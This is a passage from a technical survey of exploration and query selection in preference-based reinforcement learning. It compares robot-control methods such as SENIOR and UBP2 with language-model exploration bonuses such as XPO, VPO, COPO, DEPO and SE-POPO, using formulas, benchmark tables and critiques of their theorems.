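They also found that on many standard benchmarks for offline training, replacing all the rewards with zero or another constant often produced policies as good as those trained with the true rewards, or better. Success on those tasks therefore didn't show that a reward model was good. They kept the tasks where the reward mattered and added new ones. In one new task, the recordings show a point robot travelling between random places on a grid, while a person wants it to circle the grid anticlockwise. None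 of the recordings contains a full circuit, but the trained policy circles indefinitely by joining pieces of different trajectories.

A task like this has no current policy to label near. The final policy may use any part of the pool, so it helps if the reward model is accurate across the whole pool. Shin and colleagues used different tasks from Hu and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison. Still, together they suggest that disagreement can be a good rule for choosing clips to label when every clip in the pool is relevant, and that it does poorly in online training because many clips there are irrelevant.

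### Labelling one step ahead of the policy

Suppose a robot walks at 1 metre per second and raters have compared walks at speeds from 0.8 to 1 metre per second. The next policy update may increase the speed to 1.2 if the reward model scores faster walking higher. No rater has compared a walk at that speed, so the direction of the update depends on the reward model's extrapolation. More labels on the slowest walks won't correct an error in that extrapolation, and more labels on walks at the current speed may not either.

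Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They find that reward models are reliable on trajectories like those in the labelled data but fail on unfamiliar ones that an exploring policy produces. Failures close to the current policy do the most harm because they misdirect its next update. Their method, Proximal Policy Exploration, changes both exploration decisions by extending the robot's behaviour into nearby regions with few samples and sending raters a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories.

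Familiar trajectories keep the reward model accurate where it already works, and unfamiliar ones extend its range. This is compatible with the whole-buffer ablation, since an unfamiliar trajectory near the policy is quite different from an old one. In continuous control tasks, the method made better use of labels and of the robot's experience than the methods it was compared with. An earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024), also concentrated on regions near the policy and found that encouraging diverse feedback made substantially better use of the labels.

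### SENIOR: returning to places that people seem to like

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, use the preference data to decide where the robot should explore. Let $f_{\text{pref}}(p)$ be the density of a hand position $p$ in the preference data, which they treat as a sign that people favour it, and let $f_{\text{visit}}(p)$ be its density in the robot's own experience. The bonus depends on the ratio

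$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{pref}}(p)}{f_{\text{visit}}(p)},$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its weight starts at 0.1 and decays as RUNE's does. If a position near a lock has densities of 0.6 and 0.2, the ratio is 3. A far corner with densities of 0.01 and 0.02 has a ratio of 0.5, although the robot has visited it ten times less. RUNE would favour the corner if its reward models disagreed there. SENIOR gives almost no bonus to a place that is missing from the preference data, so it depends on earlier clips having reached the useful places.

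Its query rule looks for clips that are easy to compare. From a random batch of pairs, it keeps the 30% with the most movement of the robot's hand, then chooses pairs whose main directions of movement differ. (The calculation gives each direction as a line without an arrow, so it can't reliably tell a push from a pull.)

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with a program as the rater. The table gives success rates after a million steps for the versions based on PEBBLE.

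| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | RUNE | SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 250 | 82% | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Window Close | 250 | 60% | 26% | 80% | 98% |
| Handle Press | 250 | 42% | 80% | 58% | 94% |
| Window Open | 250 | 20% | 36% | 60% | 68% |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% | 48% | 84% |
| Average | | 53% | 53% | 60% | 86% |

SENIOR has the best result on every task, and its average reached 97% when Ni and colleagues built it on a stronger base method, Meta-Reward-Net. QPA did much better than RUNE on Door Lock and Handle Press but much worse on both window tasks. With five runs per entry, some of these gaps may be chance, but they don't support a general rule that either wide or local exploration is better.

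SENIOR's query rule is mainly meant to help people give correct labels by showing them clips with clear movement. The experiments don't test this, because the labeling program's accuracy doesn't depend on how clear the movement is. The rule's benefit here must come from something else, perhaps that clips with a lot of movement are more relevant to the task. Label accuracy would matter with human raters, since performance dropped sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong. In separate ablations, the query rule and the exploration bonus each improved on the base method. The query rule contributed most on Door Lock, and the exploration bonus was especially effective on Handle Press.

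The researchers also tracked where the robot went during the Door Lock task. Within 200,000 steps, SENIOR's bonus had concentrated the robot's visits around the lock, while RUNE showed no clear concentration there. On a physical arm, the version of SENIOR built on the stronger base opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, compared with at most 55% for any other method, and closed a box in 60%, compared with at most 35%. The researchers used the best run from each method. Because these policies had trained in a simulator, the trials test how well they transfer to a real robot, not how safely a real robot could explore.

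### UBP2: planning towards uncertainty

A bonus affects the robot's behaviour only after the policy has trained on it. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the robot plan its exploration with a learned model of how its actions change the world. At each step, the planner samples 512 short sequences of actions, imagines where each would lead, keeps the best 64, and samples again around them. After six rounds it carries out only the first action and plans afresh. The score of a sequence with $H$ steps is

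$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the predicted reward, $\bar q$ is the estimated value of everything after the planned steps, and the three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the world's dynamics and that later value. The system adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically. When the labels run out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

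Nabail and colleagues used ten Meta-World tasks, with 500 labels for the easiest and 10,000 for the hardest. They averaged success over a million steps of training, so if two methods reach the same final level, the one that learns earlier gets the higher score.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
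| Without the bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its query rule | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

A learned model of the world accounts for little of the advantage over RUNE, because planning without the bonuses and the query rule scored only 1.8 points higher than RUNE. More surprisingly, reward uncertainty, which is central to RUNE, adds almost nothing once the other parts are present, while uncertainty about the dynamics adds more than six points. The robot may have to learn how a drawer responds to its hand, which raters cannot teach it, before it can produce clips worth labelling. The ablations used only five runs per task, and some reduced versions beat the full one on individual tasks, so the small differences in the table are not reliable.

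The query rule scores each pair of clips by adding the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted probabilities that the first clip beats the second. If all three models in an ensemble predict 95%, the score is 0.95. If they predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the score is only 0.83, even though their predictions differ much more. The rule therefore favours pairs whose first clip is predicted to win. Labels on such pairs usually confirm the prediction, but they can expose a clip that the models overrate. Nabail and colleagues report that the rule did better on hard tasks than choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy.

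They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, the planner finds the best plan, and errors in the estimated value do not accumulate too fast. The proof does not derive the reward model's error from the number of comparisons, so it can't be used to decide how many labels to buy. The advantage also depends on a good model of the world. On Cheetah-run with camera images as input, the planning methods did worse than methods without a world model, although UBP2 still beat the version without bonuses.

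### When each choice pays

At the start of training, a robot needs wide exploration because its recent behaviour contains little worth comparing. Even QPA's experiments began with PEBBLE's practice period, so its first queries came from a robot that had already tried a wide range of behaviour. Local queries become more useful as the policy improves, because more of the stored clips show behaviour the robot has abandoned. Wide exploration loses one of its purposes when labelling ends, since nobody will compare what the robot finds. UBP2 stops exploring at that point, whereas RUNE's bonus fades on a fixed schedule regardless of how many labels remain.

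A small label budget does not clearly favour exploring either widely or near the current policy. It favours labelling recent clips over old ones, because each label on behaviour the robot has abandoned takes up a larger share of the total. But RUNE's exploration bonus also helped more at smaller budgets, so scarce labels are no reason to keep the robot close to what it already does. A good query rule also cannot replace an adequate budget. QPA scored only 79 on Humanoid-stand with 5,000 labels, compared with 467 with 10,000.

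The choice between exploring widely and exploring near the current policy should depend mainly on how far the robot's current behaviour is from good behaviour. A robot can learn to walk or run through small improvements, as Hopper learned its backflips, and QPA's clearest gains came on such tasks. If an arm never touches the window handle, labels on its recent movements may only teach it which failed movements are better than others. It needs an exploration bonus, a planner or a demonstration to get it to the handle.

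A project could use both a bonus and QPA, since the bonus changes the robot's behaviour and QPA changes the choice of clips. Anything the bonus led the robot to discover would appear in its latest trajectories, from which QPA draws its pairs. RUNE's bonus could be tested with queries from recent trajectories, and then with queries chosen by disagreement from all stored trajectories. The comparison would show whether uncertainty is more useful for guiding the robot than for choosing what raters see.

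## Rewarding a language model for trying uncertain responses

RUNE makes a robot explore by adding a bonus to its training reward. Researchers have built similar bonuses into language model training so that raters don't have to wait for the model to write a less familiar response by chance. Most of these methods don't estimate uncertainty directly, because that is hard for a model with billions of parameters.

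### Judging a response by the top of its error bar

Suppose the labels so far put the reward of response A at 1.0, give or take 0.2, and that of response B at 0.7, give or take 0.8. A policy that maximizes estimated reward writes A, so the reward model gets no new labels for B. The upper-confidence rule compares the tops of the two ranges, 1.2 and 1.5, and picks B. If B's reward is close to 1.5, the policy has found a better response. If not, new labels might narrow B's range to 0.4, give or take 0.3. B's upper limit would then be 0.7, below A's 1.2, and the policy would go back to A.

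RUNE applies this rule, using the disagreement among three reward models as the error bar. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that reliable error bars are extremely hard to construct for a large neural network, so they fit the rewards optimistically instead. Many reward functions fit the same labels, and an optimistic fit favors those under which the best policy earns more reward. A response that raters have never seen therefore gets a high reward until labels contradict it.

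### XPO: one extra term in the loss

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, does this inside DPO, where the policy encodes the reward as

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. XPO minimises the usual DPO loss plus one term:

$$-\sum \log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

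The responses $\tilde y_i$ come from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically generates. Because probabilities sum to one, this raises the total probability of other responses. The DPO loss discourages shifts that contradict the labels.

This counts as optimism because making a familiar response less likely while its reward stays fixed amounts to assuming that something better exists. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, the highest value that any policy can reach on a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which equals $r(x,\tilde y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for any response $\tilde y$. If $r(x,\tilde y)$ is fixed, lowering the probability of $\tilde y$ raises this value.

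The earlier three-response example shows the effect. The reference policy writes A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Suppose we know from the labels that A is better than B by 1, nobody has compared C, and half the responses sampled from the reference policy are A and half are B.

| Reward given to C (A = 1, B = 0) | C's share of responses | Average log probability of the reference responses | Value promised |
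|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −2.52 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2% | −2.54 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 75% | −3.89 | 1.14 |

All three rows fit the labels equally well, so the DPO loss is the same for each. XPO's extra term is lowest in the last row, where the policy writes C often enough for raters to see it. If raters then prefer A to C, that label adds 1.31 to the loss in the last row but only 0.31 in the first, so training pushes C's reward back down. The weight $\alpha$ has to be small enough for a few such labels to outweigh the extra term.

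XPO takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues warn that taking both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring adequately when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. The example suggests one reason. If both responses came from the policy in the last row, 56% of the pairs would compare C with itself.

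### What the theorem requires

The guarantee for XPO depends on coverability, which asks less than coverage by the reference policy. It is the smallest coverage constant that any single distribution $\mu$ could achieve for every policy under consideration:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\,\max_{\pi,\,y}\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Nobody has to know this distribution or sample from it. With three responses, a uniform $\mu$ gives a constant of 3, while the constant for the reference policy is 100. Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ comparisons, the best policy XPO has produced falls short of the optimum by at most about

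$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Rewards run from 0 to $R$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, and $V/\beta$ limits how far the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be from zero. The optimal policy must be among those considered, and raters must follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is its main advantage over passive exploration. In Xie and colleagues' two-response example, where coverability is at most 2, ordinary online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best policy for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

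For text, the theorem is harder to use. In the worst case, coverability is as large as the number of possible responses, and it is small only if the policies being considered are similar enough for one distribution to cover them all. The factor $e^{2R}$ also makes the number of comparisons grow with $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 for $R=1$ and 485 million for $R=5$. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, so training may settle on a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as $\beta$ shrinks, and exploration matters most when $\beta$ is small.

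### VPO and SELM

Two other groups published nearly the same bonus in the same week. Mei and colleagues' method, VPO, fits the reward to the labels while favouring reward functions under which the best policy has a high value. Adding a constant to every reward would raise that value without changing any predicted preference, so VPO requires the average reward of one fixed policy, the calibration policy, to be zero. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus has the same form as XPO's. Reversing the bonus's sign makes the method pessimistic instead of optimistic, so it also works for a fixed dataset.

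VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Its regret bound assumes that rewards are linear in known features. The bound contains a factor of $e^{C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the feature weights, so the theorem doesn't show the improvement at small $\beta$ that XPO's does.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives the term by rewarding the margin by which the best policy's responses beat the reference policy's. Its method, SELM, differs more in its training procedure. After each round, the newly trained policy becomes the reference policy, so the bonus pushes the model away from responses that policy favors instead of those the original model favored. SELM writes one new response to each prompt, ranks it with two answers already in the dataset, and trains on the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks second, it is dropped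 and SELM trains on the two existing answers.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that bonuses of this general form can fail to favour unfamiliar responses. The shared idea is therefore less secure than its three independent derivations might suggest.

### Counting responses that never repeat

XPO's term has no record of how often raters have already seen a response. An older approach in reinforcement learning keeps such a record: it counts visits to each state and pays a bonus that shrinks with the count. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, adapt it to language models in a method called COPO. For a prompt and response that have occurred together $N$ times, the bonus is proportional to

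$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda=1$, the bonus is 1 for a response that has never occurred, 0.5 after three occurrences and 0.1 after 99. It is the upper-confidence bonus for a linear reward in which every response has a feature of its own.

Counting whole responses is useless, however, because a long response almost never occurs twice. Nearly every response would have a count of zero and get the full bonus, even if it differed from an earlier one only by a comma.

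COPO replaces the count with a pseudo-count from a small network that learns to predict coin flips. Each time a response occurs, COPO draws a random row of +1s and −1s and trains the network to predict that row from the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. After one occurrence, the network can reproduce the row exactly, and the average squared entry of its prediction is 1. After four, the network has been trained on four unrelated rows for the same input, and its best prediction is their average. The +1s and −1s partly cancel, so the average squared entry falls to about 1/4. After $m$ occurrences it is about $1/m$, and the bonus comes from its square root.

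Two paraphrases have similar representations, so the network tends to make similar predictions for both and in effect counts them together. This makes the method usable on text. But training constrains the network's output only for responses it has seen, so whether a truly new response gets a large bonus depends on how the network generalises.

COPO adds the average bonus of the policy's own responses to the DPO objective. This raises the probability of responses with low counts, especially those the policy already scores highly.

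### Three rounds on the same prompts

VPO, SELM and COPO have all been tested in nearly the same experiment. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with paired answers. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, was used in place of human raters. Training ran for three rounds, each on a different part of the dataset. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own.

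| Starting model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 15.4% | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, VPO | 15.4% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 15.4% | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, COPO | 15.4% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 22.9% | 30.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SELM | 22.9% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 34.7% |
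| Llama-3-8B, COPO | 22.9% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% |

VPO scored higher than DPO only in the first round and ended level with it, although Mei and colleagues say that VPO beats DPO. In their other online test with a language model, which used a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts, VPO had a more erratic start than online DPO but eventually overtook it.

In each round, the model writes responses, the ranker labels them, and then training applies the bonus. The first round's comparisons therefore come from the starting model with or without the bonus, so any benefit from better comparisons can't appear before the second round. SELM's results fit this pattern. It matches DPO in the first round, is slightly behind in the second and pulls ahead in the third.

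COPO's results do not fit the idea that the bonus helps mainly by producing better comparisons. On Zephyr, COPO leads DPO by 5.9 points after the first round, before the bonus has changed any comparisons, and by 5.1 and 4.7 points after the next two. On Llama-3, the leads are 2.8, 0.4 and 2.4 points. Most of COPO's advantage must therefore come from something else. The bonus may directly improve which responses the policy favours, or the training runs may have differed in some other way. The DPO and SELM scores published with COPO are identical to those in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, so COPO's leads are measured against another group's runs.

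Bai and colleagues also noticed that in the last Zephyr round, COPO's responses grew from an average length of 1,655 to 1,739 while its length-corrected win rate fell. They suggest this is a side effect of the bonus, which a longer answer can earn just by differing from earlier ones.

### DEPO: a bonus for what past comparisons left out

A few unlucky labels can make a policy stop writing a good kind of response, as in the earlier example of underrated verse. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2026 method, DEPO, for this problem. It summarises each response by averaging the starting model's internal representations over its tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. The difference between the two summaries in a pair is $\psi$, and DEPO adds up past comparisons in a matrix like the $\Lambda$ used earlier for linear rewards:

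$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top, \qquad b(\psi) = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}.$$

The bonus $b$ is large when a pair differs in a direction that past comparisons hardly cover. In the earlier case, the totals were 100 for detail and 1 for humour. With $\lambda=\gamma=1$, a pair that differs by one unit of detail gets a bonus of 0.10, and a pair that differs by one unit of humour gets 0.71. Fifty more comparisons on humour would lower the humour bonus to 0.14.

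Generating new responses at every training step would be slow, so DEPO applies the bonus to stored comparisons. It adds to the DPO objective

$$\alpha\sum_s \sigma\big(\hat r(x_s,y'_s) + b(\psi_s)\big),$$

where $y'_s$ is one of the two responses in stored pair $s$. Maximising this sum pulls the policy back towards those responses, most strongly where the logistic curve is steep, near zero. If the policy has pushed a response's implied reward down to −2, the slope is 0.10 without a bonus and 0.25 with a bonus of 2, so the pull is more than twice as strong. For a response whose implied reward is already zero or higher, a larger bonus weakens the pull. In this form, DEPO mainly protects responses that the policy is abandoning on thin evidence. It reaches responses that nobody has compared only indirectly, through their similarity to stored ones.

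Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with $\sqrt T$. They also give a version that depends on the data, but it doesn't establish a faster rate than the worst case, $d\sqrt T$. In this version, the regret from exploration grows as $\sqrt{dT/c}$ if comparisons vary by at least $c$ on average in each of $d$ feature directions. The proof assumes that $\psi$ is never longer than 1, which limits the total variation over all directions to 1 and so $c$ to at most $1/d$. The new rate therefore equals $d\sqrt T$ when $c = 1/d$ and is larger for any smaller $c$.

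The main experiment is more informative, partly because it includes XPO. It ran for three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and a reward model of the same size as the Llama model rated the responses. The experiment also tested POPO, the method of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), which bases its bonus on the chance of winning a comparison to remove the exponential dependence on the range of rewards. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the win rates in the last two columns.

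| Method after three rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 92.8% |

The reported margins of error are mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 points, so XPO's lead over DPO in the last two columns could be due to chance. DEPO's lead is clearer. Its comparisons were also more varied, with the ten directions that varied most accounting for 59% of the total variation, against 69% for DPO and 62% for XPO. DEPO also helped in a test on programming problems, where the program that passed more test cases won each comparison. On medium-difficulty problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with DPO and to 18.8% with DEPO.

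One ablation goes against the sampling advice from XPO's theory. DEPO did better when it sampled both responses from the current policy than when it sampled one from the previous round's policy and one from the original reference policy. Its final win rate was 92.5% rather than 91.7%, and the gap in average reward was much wider. Zhang and colleagues think reference responses make comparisons too easy. The experiment doesn't rule out the problems XPO warns can occur when $\beta$ is small, but it suggests that a fixed reference response can waste labels once the policy has improved.

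### How the gains compare with ordinary online training

The bonuses usually add less than repeated rounds of DPO do without one. The table gives gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percentage points.

| Starting model | Three rounds of DPO | Further gain from a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.8 | VPO 0.0, SELM 2.1, COPO 4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, already trained on preferences | 10.3 | SELM 1.5, COPO 2.4 |
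| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned only | 25.9 | XPO 2.1, POPO 4.0, DEPO 5.4 |

The middle column overstates the effect of on-policy sampling, because each round also added more labels and more training. Kim and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, comes closer to isolating that effect. Fresh responses and labels added 4.1 points there, about as much as the larger gains from a bonus. A project that still trains on a fixed dataset should probably start collecting new comparisons before it adds a bonus, since the bonus can only improve data collected in later rounds.

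SELM offers the most direct evidence that a bonus could reduce the number of labels needed. On Zephyr, it beat a version of iterative DPO trained on twice as much data. With human raters, the reduction would be smaller if a project had to search for the right bonus weight, because each weight produces a different policy and so needs its own comparisons from the second round on. When DEPO's weight was set to a tenth or twice its best value, its win rate on prompts like those in training fell from 74.1% to 72.2% and 72.4%, respectively, no better than DPO without a bonus. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* describes testing five starting weights for POPO and XPO and making the final choice based on AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks used to compare the methods. The chosen weights fell to zero by the third round, when there were no further comparisons that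 exploration could improve.

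## When exploration bonuses collect the wrong comparisons

An exploration bonus can lead a language model to write a response whose reward is uncertain, but the resulting label can still be nearly useless if comparing that response with the other one in the pair doesn't help estimate the uncertain one's reward. Li and Yan give two small examples in which optimistic methods choose the wrong pairs for exponentially many rounds.

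### Comparing two poor responses while the best goes unseen

The first example has no prompts and only three responses, a good one with reward 1 and two poor ones with reward 0. The reference policy gives each probability 1/3. VPO, which favours reward functions that imply a high value, draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, which also starts out uniform. The first pair therefore has no good response with probability 4/9.

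After such a pair, the labels contain no information about the good response. Among the reward functions that fit the labels, VPO favors those with a larger difference between the highest value any policy could reach and the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. Li and Yan assume a calibration policy that writes the good response more than half the time, so a high reward for that response raises the amount subtracted. VPO can get a larger difference by giving the good response the minimum reward and a poor response the maximum. The table gives the resulting values for $\beta=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1.

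| What the calibration policy writes | Good response scored 1, poor ones 0 | Good response scored 0, poor ones 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good response | −0.11 | 0.96 |
| Each response a third of the time | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Only the poor responses | 0.89 | −0.04 |

In the first row, VPO picks the right-hand scores, and the new policy writes the good response less than once in 22,000 times. It favours the poor responses because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. But the next pair will almost certainly be two poor responses, and comparing them leaves that uncertainty unchanged.

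Let $r_{\max}$ be the maximum reward. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is at least 3, then with probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, the shortfall stays at 1/2 or more for up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. When the ratio is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Sampling both responses from the reference policy would have included the good response in five out of nine pairs.

The proof is sound, but the example needs a strange calibration policy, one that already writes the best response most of the time. A project with such a policy would hardly need to search for that response. With a uniform calibration policy, VPO's choice reverses, as the second row shows. Li and colleagues also note that VPO in practice uses rejected responses in place of the calibration policy. In this example the rejected responses would be poor, as in the last row, so the good response would probably appear soon. The example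 therefore shows a flaw in the general algorithm more than in the version people run.

### An opponent that always loses

XPO takes its second response from the reference policy, which avoids the first problem but can cause another. Suppose a weak response has reward 0, a decent one 6 and the best one 8. The reference policy produces the weak response 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1%. The decent response beats the weak one in 99.75% of comparisons and the best one does so in 99.97%, so the current policy's response wins nearly every comparison, whether it is the decent one or the best one.

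An optimistic fit to those labels gives both responses the maximum reward, and the policy generates them equally often. Raters who compared them directly would prefer the better one 88% of the time. But that comparison comes up in only about one round in 1,000, because it requires the reference policy to generate one of its rare responses.

In the general version, the two better responses each have a reference probability of $1/\kappa$, and their rewards are $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the shortfall can stay at 0.01 or more for up to $\min(\kappa, e^{r_{\max}}/2)$ rounds, which is 1,000 rounds here. Both guaranteed values are small, though at $\beta=0.1$ an even split between the two better responses gives a shortfall of about 0.93. The result is consistent with XPO's theorem, which already contains a factor of $e^{2R}$ for rewards between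 0 and $R$, and it shows that an exponential factor of this kind can come from the pairing rule itself and not just from a loose proof.

### Pairing the current policy with the previous one

Li and Yan's remedy is to let the calibration policy change. Each round has three steps:

1. The previous policy writes one response, the current policy writes the other, and a rater compares them.
2. The algorithm refits the rewards to all the labels, with a bonus for reward functions under which some policy would do much better than the current one.
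3. The best policy for the new rewards becomes the current policy.

A response now gets a high score because its advantage over the current policy's responses is uncertain, and the rater compares it with one of those responses. In the first example, if the initial pair doesn't include the good response, the bonus gives that response a high reward and the next policy writes it. In the second, both policies soon stop writing the weak response, and about half the pairs then compare the decent response with the best one.

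The regret of this algorithm grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds. The exponent is 0.52 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.505 at $\beta=0.02$, so regret grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$. A reference policy that underrates good responses adds a factor of $\kappa^\beta$, which is about 2 for $\kappa=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$. The other factors are polynomial. Li and Yan conjecture that the regret of any method without exponential factors must grow faster than $\sqrt T$.

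The theorem covers only a bandit without prompts, where each response in a fixed list of $A$ has its own separate reward. Parts of the bound grow with $A^2$, which makes it useless for text, where the number of possible responses is enormous and the reward model has to generalise. The pairing rule makes sense for language models, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

### SE-POPO: replacing the opponent in stages

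The second example is an extreme case of a lopsided comparison, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* expresses this as

$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in predicted preference}}{\sigma'(\Delta)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true reward difference and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. For two equally good responses the slope is 0.25, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the predicted preference corresponds to a reward error of 0.0004. At a difference of 8, the same error in preference corresponds to a reward error of about 0.3. Labels control the error in preferences, and earlier proofs converted it into an error in rewards at the worst possible slope. The exponential factor comes from that conversion.

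The paper's method, SE-POPO, makes two changes. Its bonus favours policies that might have a high chance of beating a particular opponent, whereas earlier bonuses favoured policies that might earn a high reward. It also replaces the opponent in stages. The reference policy is the first opponent and supplies the second response in every pair for a fixed number of rounds. The policy trained against it then becomes the next opponent.

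Each stage needs only a modest improvement. Against a weak opponent, the best response wins almost every time, so a policy that wins nearly as often must be better than the opponent by some constant amount. After about $R$ stages, where $R$ is the width of the reward range, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be reasonably close. When a response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in the chance of winning, a bound with no exponential factor.

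The number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy then grows as $R^7/\varepsilon^2$. For $R=5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while the corresponding factor for XPO, $e^{4R}$, is 485 million. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features. Its result applies to reward alone, without the KL penalty, and requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, which for 10,000 rounds means well below 0.01.

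The researchers left half of the bonus out of their experiments because computing that half required generating new responses throughout training. A separate test used ordinary DPO with no bonus and changed only the opponent, meaning the source of the second response.

| Second response | Win rate, round 2 | Average reward, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
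| Current policy | 87.0% | −3.35 | 91.2% | −0.02 |
| Reference policy | 86.8% | −4.09 | 89.4% | −2.63 |

(The published table swaps the two final rewards, apparently by mistake, since the paper's text matches the order given here and DPO also scores −0.02 in the main results.) The win rates show little of the difference because they are measured against the starting model, which both policies already beat easily. In the main results, XPO and SE-POPO finish with average rewards of 0.60 and 0.61. Adding a bonus therefore raised the average reward by about 0.6, while changing the second response raised it by about 2.6.

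### How a divergence penalty can cancel or reverse a bonus

Some bonuses fail even before anyone chooses a pair. Li and colleagues study the basic bonus behind VPO and SELM, which rewards a high value for the best policy after subtracting the divergence penalty. Under a KL penalty, that value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Writing the reward as $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does, gives

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}=\beta\log\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\beta\log 1=0.$$

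The bonus is zero for every policy, so adding it to the loss has no effect. This happens because preferences don't determine the overall level of the rewards. In the previous section's table, the highest of the three values, 1.14, came from the reward function that gave C a reward of 2. Subtracting 1.14 from all of that function's rewards lowers the value to zero without changing any preference or the policy. The values in the other two rows can be brought to zero in the same way.

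VPO and SELM both measure rewards relative to another policy's rewards, which fixes the reward level. The part left after the cancellation lowers the probability of familiar responses. Li and colleagues accept that XPO, VPO and SELM encourage exploration as implemented, but argue that the original derivations don't explain why.

With other penalties, the basic bonus can point the wrong way. The forward KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's responses, and the bonus then becomes, up to constants,

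$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

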